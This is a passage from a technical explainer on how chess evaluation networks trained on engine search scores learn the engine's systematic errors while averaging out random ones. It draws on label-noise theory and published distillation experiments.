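With two moves to choose from, the total error is unchanged because the overrating exactly offsets the drop in variation. With ten, the total error is 65% larger than before the search, but subtracting the overrating reduces it to 59% of the original error. The king-and-rook searches followed the same pattern.

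Black's choice one level higher lowers the score, but this only partly offsets the bias, because the scores Black chooses among are already too high and vary less than the original ones. If Black has ten equally good moves and White has ten equally good replies to each, White is still overrated by about 0.7s on average. In the experiment, White always made the last choice. If Black had made it, the bias would have favoured Black.

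Real evaluations should show less overrating, because an evaluator tends to make similar errors on neighbouring positions, which look alike. An error common to all of White's moves shifts every score equally, so it doesn't affect which move the search picks. If half of the noise variance is common to all ten moves, the overrating falls from 1.54s to about 1.09s.

A bias that affects every option equally doesn't change which move is chosen, and Sadikov and colleagues found that the bias was roughly equal in the ending they studied. But training labels also have to be comparable between positions. For example, suppose two positions are exactly equal, with White to move and noise of half a pawn. White has one adequate move and only terrible alternatives in the first position, but ten equally good moves in the second. A 1-ply search scores the first at 0.00 on average and the second at +0.77,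 which the Lichess curve converts to a 57% chance of winning instead of 50%. Since the number of good options is partly visible on the board, a student could learn this difference as if it were chess knowledge.

A deeper search can rank moves better while distorting the scores that serve as labels. A developer who checks only whether the search picks better moves as depth increases will miss this distortion. In small endings, the developer can detect it by using a tablebase to identify drawn positions, then checking whether their average search score moves away from zero with depth.

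### Errors that more search does not soon repair

A search can still help when errors in the static evaluation are random, because some of the scores are right. It is less likely to help in a fortress, where extra material is not enough to break through, because the static evaluation counts that material as an advantage at the end of nearly every line.

A search has difficulty establishing that the stronger side will never make progress. The rules allow a draw after 50 moves by each side, or 100 plies, without a capture or a pawn move. The stronger side can restart the count by pushing a spare pawn or giving up a piece. Guid's deepest searches of fortresses reached 20 plies, a fifth of that distance. Tablebases can show whether a position is a draw only if it has seven or fewer pieces, and a fortress made of interlocked pawns often has more.

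Strong Go programs similarly misjudge a known class of positions, even when they search heavily. The search explores more lines but scores them with the same network, so the error recurs in each line that stops before the outcome is clear from the board.

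## Why random errors average out in training and systematic ones are learned

If a search consistently overrates fortresses, a student trained on its scores will learn to overrate them too. But a search may also overrate some positions and underrate others that look the same to the student. The student has to give them all the same score, so the errors partly cancel.

### The average label

Developers often train a student to predict scores with squared loss, which penalises it on each position by the square of the gap between its score and the label. Suppose the student cannot tell the positions in some group apart, so it gives them all the same score s. If their labels average m, then

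average of (label − s)² = variance of the labels + (m − s)².

The student cannot change the variance of the labels, so the penalty is lowest when its score s equals their mean m. Each label is the true value plus the reference's error. With enough labels, the student's score therefore approaches the average true value in the group plus the reference's average error there.

Suppose a group of positions is drawn, and so worth 50% to White, and the reference's errors on them average zero with a standard deviation of 20 points. The average of 100 independent labels typically misses 50% by about 2 points, and the average of 10,000 by about 0.2. If the drawn positions are instead fortresses that the reference overrates by 30 points on average, the labels average about 80%, and collecting 10,000 of them only brings the student closer to 80%.

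Errors cancel in this way only if they average zero. The backed-up values in the king-and-rook experiment were too high on average, so a student trained on them would learn the same bias.

The choice of loss also affects which errors the student learns. A student trained to minimise absolute error instead of squared error converges on the median label. If a reference misses a tactic in 5% of similar positions and is 90 points too high in each, the average label rises by 4.5 points, while the median hardly changes.

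### Yes/no verdicts

*Learning From Noisy Examples* (Angluin and Laird, 1988) analyses the simplest kind of error in yes/no labels, where each label is wrong with the same probability p, independently of the others and of the case itself. Its example is a customs official who learns to recognise smugglers by searching every traveller. The official sometimes overlooks a smuggler's stash, or catches an honest traveller because someone else has hidden contraband in their luggage. If p is one half, the labels contain no information, but at any lower p most labels for any kind of case are still right.

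Suppose a student is wrong on a share d of cases. It disagrees with a label if the student is wrong and the label is right, which has probability (1 − p)d, or if the student is right and the label is wrong, which has probability p(1 − d). Together these give

disagreement = p + (1 − 2p)d.

Since 1 − 2p is positive, the student with the fewest true errors also has the lowest expected disagreement with the noisy labels. Diochnos (2026), in *Fundamentals for Binary Classification Under Label Noise*, notes that this is true even if none of the available students is perfect. With enough noisy labels, training therefore favours the most accurate student.

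The noise makes good and bad students harder to distinguish. With correct labels, a student that is wrong on 5% of cases disagrees with the labels 5 percentage points more often than a perfect student does. When each label has a p = 40% chance of being wrong, the difference is only 1 point. Chance variation in a measured rate shrinks with the square root of the number of labels, so detecting a difference one fifth as large takes about 25 times as many labels. In general, the number needed grows by a factor of about 1/(1 − 2p)².

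| Wrong labels | Difference that remains | Labels needed, compared with p near zero |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 80% | 1.6 times |
| 20% | 60% | 2.8 times |
| 40% | 20% | 25 times |
| 45% | 10% | 100 times |

*Crowdsourced PAC Learning under Classification Noise* (2019) derives the same factor for majority votes among workers who label the same item. When 10% of labels are wrong, the majority of three independent labels is right 97% of the time. When 40% are wrong, it takes about 90 labels to reach the same accuracy.

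In *Learning with Noisy Labels* (2013), Natarajan, Dhillon and colleagues reversed labels at random in several benchmarks. On one two-dimensional benchmark, a standard classifier with no correction for noise was 90.8% accurate after training on clean labels, 90.6% with a fifth of the labels reversed and 88.5% with two fifths reversed. Accuracy fell more on small data sets. On Heart, a benchmark of 270 cases, even a method designed for noisy labels fell from 83% with a fifth reversed to 57% with two fifths reversed, when always guessing the more common answer would score about 56%.

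The limit of one half applies only when there are two possible verdicts. If wrong answers are spread over many alternatives, the right answer can be the most common even though most labels are wrong. In *A Taxonomy of Transcendence*, Abreu, Zhang and colleagues (2025) trained a language model on text from 100 simulated experts who each knew only 20% of the facts, and the model answered more than 80% of questions correctly.

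Random errors still distort a student's output probabilities. If each label has a 10% chance of being wrong, the student learns to give a position that is certain to be won a 90% probability of winning, because 90% of such positions are labeled "winning".

### Two data sets with the same error rate

Suppose a reference labels positions by whether White is winning, and a developer trains a student on each of two large data sets. In the first, a random 10% of the labels are wrong. In the second, 10% of the positions are draws because blocked pawns keep White from using an extra piece, but the reference labels them all as winning. The other labels in that set are correct. The student can recognise blocked positions and has enough data to learn any pattern in the labels.

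| | Random errors | Errors on blocked positions |
|---|---|---|
| Labels that are wrong | 10% | 10% |
| Student's true error | 0% | 10% |
| Student's agreement with held-out labels | 90% | 100% |
| Agreement of a perfect evaluator | 90% | 90% |

When label errors are random, the student can be perfect and still disagree with 10% of the held-out labels, because those labels are wrong. If the errors fall on blocked positions instead, the student learns them and agrees with every held-out label, even though it is wrong on 10% of positions. A perfect evaluator would score lower than that student on the same labels.

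A student can even be wrong more often than its reference. Suppose 10% of positions are blocked, and the reference mislabels some of these, but the student can't distinguish them from the other blocked positions. If the reference mislabels 40% of the blocked positions, 4% of all labels are wrong, but the student learns the majority label and gets every position right. If the reference mislabels 60% of them, 6% of all labels are wrong, and the student gets all the blocked positions wrong, for an error rate of 10%. If the student is trained to predict scores with squared loss, its error on blocked positions instead grows in proportion to the share that the reference mislabels.

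### Why an engine's fixed mistakes can look random

In the noise models above, labelling the same case again could give a different answer. But a single-threaded engine at a fixed depth gives a position the same label every time, with the same error if there is one, so a developer cannot remove the error by collecting three labels and taking the majority.

A search error can average out in training because the student learns from many positions at once, but whether it does depends on the student as well as the engine. Suppose the reference overrates a position because it stops one ply before a piece is lost, and underrates a similar position because it stops one ply before a piece is won. A student that does not search may be unable to distinguish the two. It then gives both a score close to their average label, and the errors cancel as if they were random. A student that could distinguish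 the positions would learn both errors.

A developer can make some of these fixed errors vary by changing the hash table size or mirroring the board, as in the consistency tests described earlier. Averaging labels over several such variations would reduce those errors, but it would not help with a fortress that the search overrates in every variation.

A reference that samples solution attempts varies between runs. Li, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Training Data Efficiency in Multimodal Process Reward Models*, use labels that mark a reasoning step as correct if at least one of 16 attempts to continue from it reaches the right answer. Their mathematical analysis treats label errors as random reversals at a constant rate, but they acknowledge that the real rate depends on the step. If a model can easily recover from a kind of wrong step, nearly every set of 16 attempts will include a success,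 so the label will be wrong almost every time, much like an engine's evaluation of a fortress.

### Larger students and more data

Giving the same student more data brings its scores closer to the average labels of the groups it can distinguish. A larger student can also distinguish more groups, which affects its accuracy in two ways. With squared loss and plentiful data, its average squared error against the truth is the sum of

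- the variation in the truth within each group, which it cannot predict, and
- the square of the reference's average error in each group, which it has learned.

Making the groups finer reduces the first part but tends to increase the second. The table below uses invented numbers to show both effects. Each row represents many positions with the same true value and the same label, given as White's expected score in percent. A and B are draws, and C and D are losses for White. The small student cannot distinguish any of the rows, the medium one can distinguish draws from losses, and the large one can distinguish all four.

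| Position | Truth | Label | Small student | Medium student | Large student |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 50 | 70 | 30 | 50 | 70 |
| B | 50 | 30 | 30 | 50 | 30 |
| C | 0 | 20 | 30 | 10 | 20 |
| D | 0 | 0 | 30 | 10 | 0 |
| Root-mean-square error | | 17.3 | 25.5 | 7.1 | 17.3 |

The medium student is more accurate than its reference because the errors on A and B cancel. The large student reproduces every label, including the wrong ones. A developer checking against held-out labels would not see that the large student had become less accurate, because agreement with those labels improves at every step.

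Real students may not follow this curve. If the reference's errors are small compared with those the student makes because it still can't tell some positions apart, a larger student will be more accurate. A network fast enough to run inside a search is also unlikely to predict every random error of a search through thousands of positions. But the errors that a student of any size learns first tend to have simple, common causes, such as blocked pawns.

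A large network can also memorise the labels of individual training cases without finding a pattern in them. Liu (2021), in *Understanding Instance-Level Label Noise*, models a network that has memorised its labels completely. If a case appears three times and two of its labels are wrong, the network gives the wrong answer two thirds of the time. Frequent cases do the most damage in this model. Liu assumes that each appearance gets a new, independent label, so most of a case's labels can still be correct. With a deterministic engine, a common opening position that the engine misjudges would get the same wrong label every time.

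Comparing a student's agreement with training labels to its agreement with held-out labels can reveal whether it has memorised random errors. If a random 10% of labels are wrong, a student that agrees with 98% of its training labels must have memorised many of the wrong ones, because its expected agreement on new positions cannot exceed 90%. The comparison cannot reveal systematic errors, because the student agrees with those on new positions too.

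### Correcting for known error rates

Error rates often differ between winning positions and other positions, which is called class-dependent noise. For example, an engine that overrates extra material will mislabel drawn positions as winning more often than it mislabels winning positions as drawn. It might label 10% of winning positions "not winning" and 30% of the other positions "winning".

If a search labels 90% of winning positions and 30% of other positions "winning", its errors do no lasting harm where the student can distinguish the two kinds, since most positions of each kind are still labeled correctly. The errors matter where the student is unsure. If White is winning in a share q of a group of similar positions, the share labeled "winning" is 0.9q + 0.3(1 − q), which exceeds one half when q exceeds one third. The student will therefore call the whole group winning even when almost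 two thirds of its positions are not. A developer who knows the two rates can correct this by requiring 60% of the labels to be "winning" instead of 50%.

Natarajan and colleagues showed how to build such a correction into the loss itself. Let a be the share of "yes" cases with a wrong label and b the share of "no" cases with a wrong label. If L(yes) and L(no) are the student's ordinary penalties when the correct answer is yes or no, the corrected penalties are

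for the label "yes": [(1 − b) L(yes) − a L(no)] / (1 − a − b)

for the label "no": [(1 − a) L(no) − b L(yes)] / (1 − a − b).

The table applies these formulas to the engine above, with an ordinary penalty of 1 for a wrong verdict and 0 for a right one.

| Student's verdict | Penalty if the label is "winning" | Penalty if the label is "not winning" | Average penalty if White is winning | Average penalty if White is not winning |
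|---|---|---|---|---|
| Winning | −0.17 | 1.50 | 0 | 1 |
| Not winning | 1.17 | −0.50 | 1 | 0 |

On average, the penalties are the same as correct labels would give, though the penalty for any single label may look odd. For example, if White is winning and the student agrees, 90% of the labels give a penalty of −0.17 and 10% give 1.50, which average to about zero. The method works whenever a + b is less than 1. It can therefore recover the truth even if 60% of drawn positions are labeled "winning", provided that winning positions get that label more often.

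The correction makes individual penalties more variable, so the student needs more labels. Van Rooyen and Williamson (2015) prove in *Learning in the Presence of Corruption* that if such a correction can undo the noise, their bound on the error still shrinks with the square root of the number of labels, and the noise only multiplies it by a constant. The noise rates needn't be exact. When Natarajan and colleagues deliberately used incorrect rates, accuracy across six benchmarks mostly stayed close to the accuracy with correct rates, although it fell as the rates became less accurate.

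### When the error rate depends on the position

The rates in these formulas depend only on a position's true answer, but a reference's error rate usually also depends on the position itself, which makes the noise input-dependent. In principle, a student can still learn the right verdict for every kind of position it can distinguish, as long as fewer than half of the labels for each kind are wrong. Diochnos calls noise with this limit Massart noise.

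A student with limited capacity cannot get everything right, and input-dependent noise can change which student looks best. Suppose one student is wrong on 4% of all positions, all of them in a category where every label is correct. Another is wrong on 10%, all in a category where 40% of the labels are wrong. The first student's mistakes add 4 percentage points to its disagreement with the labels. The second student's mistakes add only 10 × (0.6 − 0.4) = 2 points, because they disagree with 60% of the labels there and correct answers would have disagreed with 40%. Training therefore selects the second student, even though it makes more than twice as many mistakes.

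*Robustness to Label Noise Depends on the Shape of the Noise Distribution* (2022) supports this concern with theory and experiments. Classifiers tolerated uniform and class-dependent errors up to a tipping point. When the errors depended on the input and affected cases with a clear correct answer, accuracy was much lower even with little noise. On real data, methods designed to cope with noisy labels generally failed to handle these input-dependent errors.

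Correcting for the average error rate does not solve the problem. In the data set with errors on blocked positions, the developer might know that 10% of labels are wrong and set both a and b to 10%. The corrected penalty is then −0.125 for matching a label and 1.125 for contradicting it. All blocked positions are still labeled "winning", so the student still learns to call them winning.

The labels alone are not enough to estimate the missing rates. With uniform noise, Angluin and Laird could estimate p from the lowest rate at which any candidate rule disagrees with the labels, because a perfect rule disagrees with every wrong label and no others. In the blocked-position data set, some candidate rule matches every label, so the same method would give an error rate of zero.

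Suppose the reference labels 80% of the positions in some group as winning for White. White may be winning in all of them and the reference wrong in 20%, or White may be winning in none and the reference wrong in 80%. The labels would look the same in either case, however many the developer collects. Van Rooyen and Williamson point out that, in general, when noise cannot be undone, two different truths may produce identical data.

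The developer can avoid this problem if a more reliable source supplies some correct verdicts for each kind of position. If those verdicts show that the reference is wrong about every blocked position, the developer can reverse those labels. If it is wrong about exactly half of them, regardless of which answer is correct, the labels are useless and the developer should discard them. Tablebases can provide such verdicts only for endings with few pieces. Rare kinds of position are also difficult because they provide few labels to average. Liu shows that on rare cases, a corrected loss can do worse than memorising the noisy labels, even when the developer knows the error rates.

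## Experiments on what students inherit from a reference that errs

The analysis so far predicts that a student will average out a reference's random errors and learn its systematic ones. Several research groups have run relevant experiments, in which some students became better than the sources they learned from and others copied mistakes peculiar to their own reference.

### Students that outperform their sources

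Zhang, Zhu and colleagues (2024), in *Transcendence*, trained three small language models on human chess games from Lichess. Each model learned to predict the next character in the text of a game, without a board or the rules. The first was trained only on games by players rated up to 1000, the second up to 1300 and the third up to 1500.

Such a model gives each possible continuation a probability, and a setting called temperature controls how strongly it favors the most probable ones. Suppose 40% of players find the best move in some position, and the rest make various mistakes, each chosen by no more than 10% of players. At a temperature of 1, the model picks the best move 40% of the time, as the players do. Near 0, it almost always picks the most common move, as if the players had voted, and in this position that is the best move.

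Zhang and colleagues proved that at a temperature of 1, a model that matches its data exactly cannot outperform the best player in it. If every player is equally likely to supply each move, the model's expected result is the average of theirs. To test lower temperatures, they had each model play 300 games against Stockfish at three reduced strengths. At a temperature of 0.001, the models trained on players rated up to 1000 and up to 1300 both reached about 1500.

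Most of the improvement came from a small share of positions. In games by the first model, lowering the temperature from 1 to 0.001 raised its Stockfish-estimated chance of winning by an average of 2.15 percentage points per move, but by more than 5 points in some positions. The share of its moves that matched Stockfish's first choice rose from 22.6% to 29.6%.

The third model did not exceed its limit of 1500. Zhang and colleagues suggest that a player rated 1000 resembles a 1500 player who makes random mistakes, but that the same relation does not hold between a 1500 player and a 2000 player. If most 1500 players misjudge the same positions, a vote among them repeats the misjudgement. In support of this explanation, Zhang and colleagues found that players in the 1500 data varied less in their choice of move. But they could measure this only in positions that occurred more than 100 times,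 mainly openings, and had only three data sets to compare.

Abreu and colleagues describe when a student can outperform the experts it learns from. A vote among the experts works only if their errors are uncorrelated. When experts share misconceptions, the student can still outperform them all if each expert writes more about familiar subjects than unfamiliar ones, because most of the text on any subject then comes from experts who know it. In simulations with specialists who each knew only 1% or 10% of the facts, the student became almost perfectly accurate once there were enough specialists and they kept mostly to their own subjects.

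Another experiment used questions that required one fact from each of two experts, so no single expert could answer them. The model got 34% of these right, compared with 20% for a simple guess based on which words occur together. When it could write out the intermediate step, it got more than 60% right.

Labels from a single engine offer little of this variety. Some of the engine's errors cancel because the student cannot distinguish the positions involved, but the average includes no second expert with different weaknesses. A developer can introduce some specialisation by labelling small endings with a tablebase and everything else with a search.

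### Students that already know the task

A student can also outperform its reference because it has learned something useful elsewhere. *Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (Burns, Izmailov and colleagues, 2023) studied this by training strong language models on labels from weak ones, using language benchmarks, chess puzzles and data for training reward models. The OpenAI researchers used this setup to imitate human supervision of future AI systems, in which the supervisors will be weaker than the models if the models do work that people cannot reliably check.

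EleutherAI, a research group that ran similar experiments, gives the usual measure of success, the performance gap recovered:

PGR = (student − weak supervisor) / (ceiling − weak supervisor).

The ceiling is the score of the same strong model after training on correct labels. If the supervisor scores 60%, the ceiling is 80%, and the student scores 70%, the student has recovered half of the gap between supervisor and ceiling. A student that imitates its supervisor perfectly, including its flaws, recovers none of the gap.

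In OpenAI's *Weak-to-strong generalization*, Burns and colleagues trained GPT-4 on language tasks using labels from a model at the level of GPT-2. They found that ordinary training on weak labels left strong models far from their full ability. When they changed the loss to encourage the student to be confident, even when it contradicted the label, GPT-4 typically performed between GPT-3 and GPT-3.5. OpenAI called the method a proof of concept with important limitations.

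These models are long out of date, but the explanation still matters for choosing a student. GPT-4 had already learned a great deal about language in its earlier training, so the weak labels mainly had to bring out what it had learned. A small chess network that starts from random weights has no earlier training, so if its reference scores every fortress as a win, it has no other evidence that a fortress is a draw.

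### Networks that repeat their own reference's mistakes

*How Far Can Foundation Models Be Distilled for Efficient Jet Tagging?* (Agarwal, Khare and Kumar, 2026) examined which mistakes students copy. A jet is a narrow spray of particles produced in a collider. The networks had to tell top-quark jets apart from background jets, which came from lighter quarks or gluons. The researchers trained each of five small networks with each of six references, making 30 pairs, and also without a reference.

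They set each network's threshold to accept half of the top-quark jets, then counted the background jets it wrongly accepted. The table shows the average counts for one student, a small transformer, with the weakest and the strongest reference.

| Reference | Student's training | Mistakes the reference also makes | Other mistakes | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weakest | Without reference | 329 | 185 | 514 |
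| Weakest | With reference | 372 | 87 | 459 |
| Strongest | Without reference | 211 | 303 | 514 |
| Strongest | With reference | 235 | 100 | 335 |

Even a student trained without the reference shares many of the reference's mistakes, presumably because some jets are hard for any network. Training with the reference adds to these shared mistakes but removes many more of the mistakes that only the student makes. Agarwal and colleagues found the same pattern in all 30 pairs.

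Another comparison confirmed that students copy their own reference. When two references disagreed about a background jet, the student trained with the reference that accepted the jet was more likely to accept it too. The jet's difficulty cannot explain this, because both students classified the same jet.

The effect also depended on the reference's confidence, which Agarwal and colleagues defined as the probability it gave to the correct answer. They split each class of jets into ten equal groups by their strongest reference's confidence. In the most confident groups, every student already agreed with the reference. In most other groups, training with the reference moved the student towards it and made the student more accurate. The exception was the least confident tenth of top-quark jets, about half of which the reference mistook for background. On these jets, the student trained alone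 did better than the reference, and training with the reference made the student worse.

A developer needs the correct answers to sort cases this way. A reference that puts almost all its probability on a wrong answer leaves very little for the right one, so it counts as unconfident here even though its output looks confident.

The experiment may understate what a chess student would inherit if it learned only from search scores, because the jet students also learned from the correct labels. These labels had a weight of 0.3 in the loss, against 0.7 for the reference's probabilities, and they helped some students outperform their reference. Every student of the weakest reference did so.

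### Errors on single answers and errors about a kind of question

Yue and Vance (2026), in *Blind Spots Travel, Knowledge Stays Home*, separated errors on individual cases from errors about a recognisable kind of case. In 814 training runs, they taught two language models, Llama 3.1 and Qwen2.5, to answer short factual questions from memory or say "I don't know". A grader accepted or rejected each answer. Many graders were language-model judges, and others used an answer key or errors Yue and Vance had placed by hand. An accepted answer earned a reward of 1, a rejected answer 0 and "I don't know" 0.5. Each run used 750 questions for training and about 750 new ones for testing.

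These students answer or abstain, and they receive the grader's verdicts as rewards instead of learning to predict them, so they are not pure evaluators. But choosing whether to answer resembles evaluation, because answering is the better choice only if the grader is likely to accept the answer.

The effect of a judge's errors on single answers was mostly limited to the training questions. On those questions, a judge accepted its own student's wrong answers 34 percentage points more often than other judges did, because the student had learned which mistakes that judge would reward. On new questions, the gap was only 3 points.

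Yue and Vance checked this with a grader whose errors had no learnable pattern. It accepted an arbitrary but fixed 35% of all wrong question-and-answer pairs. After the students' training, the grader accepted 83% to 85% of their wrong answers to training questions, but 35% to 36% of their wrong answers to new questions, as expected by chance. The students had memorised individual errors and learned nothing that applied to new questions.

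The next table gives the effect of several kinds of grader error on new questions, as a share of their effect on training questions.

| Grader's error | Share carried over |
|---|---|
| Accepts wrong answers chosen by an arbitrary rule | 1% |
| Rejects right answers to a random half of each type of question | 4% |
| Accepts wrong answers that other judges tend to reject | 9% |
| Rejects right answers because the judge is strict | 17–27% |
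| Accepts wrong answers that all the judges accept | 26% |
| Accepts long wrong answers | 67% |
| Rejects most right answers to certain types of question | 77–87% |

Students inherit errors that depend on features of their input, such as answer length or question type, much more than they inherit arbitrary errors.

### How twelve verdicts removed a category

The clearest case involved the capitals of former states, such as the Roman Empire and Yugoslavia. Each judge gave a probability that an answer was correct, and Yue and Vance raised the acceptance threshold to teach the students to abstain. At the strictest setting, one judge accepted only answers it scored above 0.98, so it rejected "Rome" as the capital of the Roman Republic, which it had scored at 0.96.

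Only 17 of the 750 training questions asked for the capital of a former state. Llama answered 12 of them correctly before training, and this judge rejected 11 of those answers. Before training, Llama could also name 187 other former-state capitals, none of which appeared in the training questions. After training, it answered "I don't know" for 98% of them, but it still answered almost all the questions about present-day capitals. When Yue and Vance blocked the words "I don't know", it gave the right answer for 94% of the capitals it had been refusing to name, so training had suppressed the answers without erasing them.

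To test whether so few verdicts could be responsible, they replaced the judge with fixed lists of rejections copied from judges. They changed only the verdicts on the twelve correct answers. The lenient list came from the same judge at a lower threshold and accepted as many answers as the answer key did. The strict list came from a different judge, Mistral, and accepted about 35%. The table shows how many former-state capitals each student knew but then refused to give.

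| Verdict list | Correct answers rejected, out of 12 | Llama refuses | Qwen refuses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lenient | 0 | 5% | Not tested |
| Lenient | 12 | 90% | Not tested |
| Strict | 0 | 31% | 15% |
| Strict | 4 | 85% | 41% |
| Strict | 8 | 91% | 81% |
| Strict | 12 | 97% | 76% |

The lenient figures are averages of three runs, and the strict figures are averages of two. Runs varied considerably. With the strict list and none of the twelve rejected, one Llama run refused 9% of the capitals and the other refused 54%. But for both students, every run with all twelve rejected refused more than every run with none rejected.

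### A student more extreme than its judge

The students' refusal rates differed from their judges' rejection rates. With strict judges, Llama refused 62% to 95% of the former-state capitals that its own judge would have accepted. It was also more lenient than its judge on questions about present-day states. One judge, OLMo, rejected 84% of the former-state capitals that Llama got right and 46% of the present-day ones. After training with OLMo, Llama refused 89% of those former-state capitals and 5% of the present-day ones.

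The reward helps explain this. Suppose a grader accepts a share a of the answers to some kind of question, and the student cannot predict which ones. Answering gives an average reward of a and abstaining gives 0.5, so the student does best by answering every question of that kind if a is above 0.5 and none if it is below. The same majority rule made a student in an earlier example call every blocked position a win once the reference mislabelled more than half of them.

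Rejecting four correct answers may have done so much damage because it left Llama earning a reward on only eight of the 17 former-state questions, slightly under half. Llama had failed to answer five others correctly before training, and the strict list accepted hardly any wrong answers.

But it does not explain everything. At a more lenient setting, another judge rejected only 30% of Llama's right answers about former states, yet Llama refused 42% of them after training. Qwen was less extreme and usually refused fewer former-state capitals than its judge rejected.

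### Why a vote of five judges did not help

Averaging several references removes errors only if the references make different ones. On the question set that included the capitals, four strict judges from different laboratories often made the same errors. When one rejected a right answer, at least two of the other three also rejected it 76% to 88% of the time, depending on the judge and the student.

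Yue and Vance then trained students on the majority verdict of five judges, again at the strict setting. Overall, the majority separated right answers from wrong ones better than any single judge did. But it rejected ten or eleven of the twelve former-state answers, and the students refused 85% (Qwen) and 95% (Llama) of the former-state capitals they had known.

References with more knowledge avoided the problem. With Claude Sonnet 5.5 as the judge, neither student refused any former-state capital it had known. Yue and Vance also tried training without an outside judge. They sampled 32 answers to each question from the untrained student and rewarded the most common one if at least 20 samples agreed. Students trained this way refused 9% and 11% of the capitals. This method works only for a student that already has the knowledge, as a language model can but a chess network trained from scratch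 does not.

The results may not apply everywhere, because the answers were short and Yue and Vance penalised the students for moving far from their original behaviour. Without that penalty, between 22% and 94% of the answers to new questions changed. They also found a second lost category, questions asking which country a place is in. Llama refused 83% of the ones it had previously been sure of and answered correctly. But in a separate task about refusing requests, the judges' errors were not concentrated in any category, so that test could not show whether such errors spread.

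### Measuring the distance from the truth during training

Tiapkin, Calandriello and colleagues (2025), in *On Teacher Hacking in Language Model Distillation*, used three language models. They defined the responses of the first, the oracle, as the truth. They trained the second, the reference, on the oracle's responses, and the third, the student, on the reference's outputs. They tracked the student's distance from both the oracle and the reference.

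Teacher hacking is a period in training when the student gets closer to its reference but further from the truth. This can happen even when the reference is good. For example, a student that starts closer to the truth than its reference may have to move away from the truth to match the reference.

Tiapkin and colleagues found that teacher hacking occurred when they trained the student repeatedly on a fixed set of the reference's responses, but not when the reference or the student generated new responses during training. They attribute the difference to the variety of the data. They also recommend using more varied prompts or a larger fixed set, both of which take less computation than generating new responses during training.

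They also found a possible warning sign of teacher hacking. The student's distance from its reference at first shrank according to a power law, which appears as a straight line when both axes are logarithmic, and teacher hacking began when the distance departed from that line. A developer can watch for this change without knowing the truth, but a curve that stays on the line doesn't show that the reference is right.

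For chess, these results suggest labelling many different positions instead of training for longer on a small set. However, more labels do not correct the reference's systematic errors, such as those on fortresses.

Language-model references also vary in how well they recognise correct work. *Distillation Traps and Guards* (Zhan, Jing and colleagues, 2026) compared the scores that a reference would give to students' correct and incorrect solutions to the same problems in one form of training. On five sets of mathematics and knowledge questions, the references favoured the incorrect solution on 22% to 66% of prompts. Larger references were only slightly better on most sets. On one set of difficult knowledge questions they were worse, and the rate rose from 59.7% for a reference with 8 billion parameters to 65.6% for one with 32 billion.

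### What the headline measures missed

The students that outperformed their sources had other information about the right answer. The chess models learned from many players whose mistakes differed, GPT-4 drew on its earlier training, and the jet networks also saw correct labels. The students of strict judges had useful knowledge too, but learned from the reward to withhold it. Such information therefore protects a student from its source's errors only if training still rewards the student for using it.

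The usual measure of success also made some of the damage hard to see.

| Experiment | Headline measure | What it could miss |
|---|---|---|
| Zhang and colleagues | Chess rating | Misjudgements common to most of the players |
| Burns and colleagues | Performance gap recovered | Which of the supervisor's errors the student kept |
| Agarwal and colleagues | Share of background jets rejected | An increase in mistakes shared with the reference |
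| Yue and Vance | Accuracy and abstention rate | The loss of most of one category |
| Tiapkin and colleagues | Distance from the reference | A growing distance from the truth |

Yue and Vance found that an average can hide the loss of a category of questions. They compared students of strict judges with students of graders that rejected right answers at random, choosing runs in which the two groups abstained equally often. Per 100 new questions, the judges' students refused 25.5 that they had known how to answer, and the other students refused 26.6. Although these totals were almost the same, the judges' students concentrated their refusals on the kinds of question that their judges doubted.

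A chess student trained from scratch on one engine's scores has fewer safeguards than any of these students. It has no other experts to average over, no earlier knowledge and no correct labels, although it sees a large and varied set of positions. None of these experiments trained a student on search scores alone and checked it against exact results, so they indicate which errors such a student is likely to learn, but not how many.

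## Choosing the search budget and making the labels

With a fixed amount of computing time, a developer can make many labels with a shallow search or a few with a deep one. Suppose each label records whether White is winning. A shallow search takes 1 unit of computing time and is wrong for 20% of positions, and a deep search takes 8 units and is wrong for 10%. If the errors are random, the earlier formula for the number of labels needed implies that a label with probability p of being wrong is worth about (1 − 2p)² correct labels.

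| | Shallow search | Deep search |
|---|---|---|
| Labels for 8,000 units | 8,000 | 1,000 |
| Worth of one label, in correct labels | 0.36 | 0.64 |
| Worth of all the labels | 2,880 | 640 |

For the same computing time, the shallow labels carry 4.5 times as much information. The deep search would be better only if it took less than about 1.8 times as long as the shallow one (0.64/0.36).

This leaves out the computing time needed to find each position and train the student on it. If that adds 8 units per label, a shallow label takes 9 units and a deep one 16, and the two choices are equally good. Deep labels are also better if the developer is short of positions rather than computing time, because repeating the same deterministic search on a position gives the same label.

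The comparison changes if the shallow search's extra errors are systematic. Suppose it mislabels every position in which a piece is about to be trapped, and these positions make up 10% of the data. Its other errors and all of the deep search's errors are random. A student that can recognise such positions will get them wrong however many shallow labels it trains on, but would get them right with enough deep labels.

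To find out which case applies, the developer can label a sample at both budgets and train a simple classifier to predict, from the position alone, which shallow verdicts the deep search will reverse. If the classifier succeeds, the extra errors have a pattern that a student could learn too. The developer can then use the deep search only for the affected kinds of position. In the example, that would use an average of 1.7 units per label instead of 8.

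### ChessBench

In *Amortized Planning with Large-Scale Transformers*, Ruoss, Delétang and colleagues (2024), mostly at Google DeepMind, made a very large data set with a small search budget for each label. They took 10 million games from Lichess, removed duplicate positions, and had Stockfish 16 spend 50 milliseconds evaluating each legal move in each position. The data set, ChessBench, has 15.3 billion labels, which amount to about 24 years of computing time for a single engine.

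Their students were transformers, the type of network used in language models. Given a position and a move, a student predicts Stockfish's win percentage after that move. To play, it scores every legal move and picks the highest-scoring one, without searching. The table shows ratings from a tournament between the programs, and the share of 10,000 chess puzzles that each one solved.

| Player | Rating | Puzzles solved |
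|---|---|---|
| Student with 9 million parameters | 2025 | 88.9% |
| Student with 136 million parameters | 2259 | 94.5% |
| Student with 270 million parameters | 2299 | 95.4% |
| Reference: Stockfish, 50 ms per legal move | 2711 | 99.8% |
| Stockfish, 1.5 s per position | 2935 | 100.0% |

The largest student reached a Lichess rating of 2895 against humans, which is grandmaster level, but only 2299 against other programs. Ruoss and colleagues suggest that humans resign positions the student might have failed to win, that programs punish its occasional tactical mistakes more severely, and that ratings from the two groups may not be comparable.

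They also tested whether longer searches would make better labels, using the smallest student and 1 million games.

| Search time per label | Puzzles solved | Best move matches the reference's |
|---|---|---|
| 0.05 s | 84.0% | 62.2% |
| 0.1 s | 85.4% | 62.5% |
| 0.2 s | 84.3% | 62.6% |
| 0.5 s | 83.3% | 63.0% |

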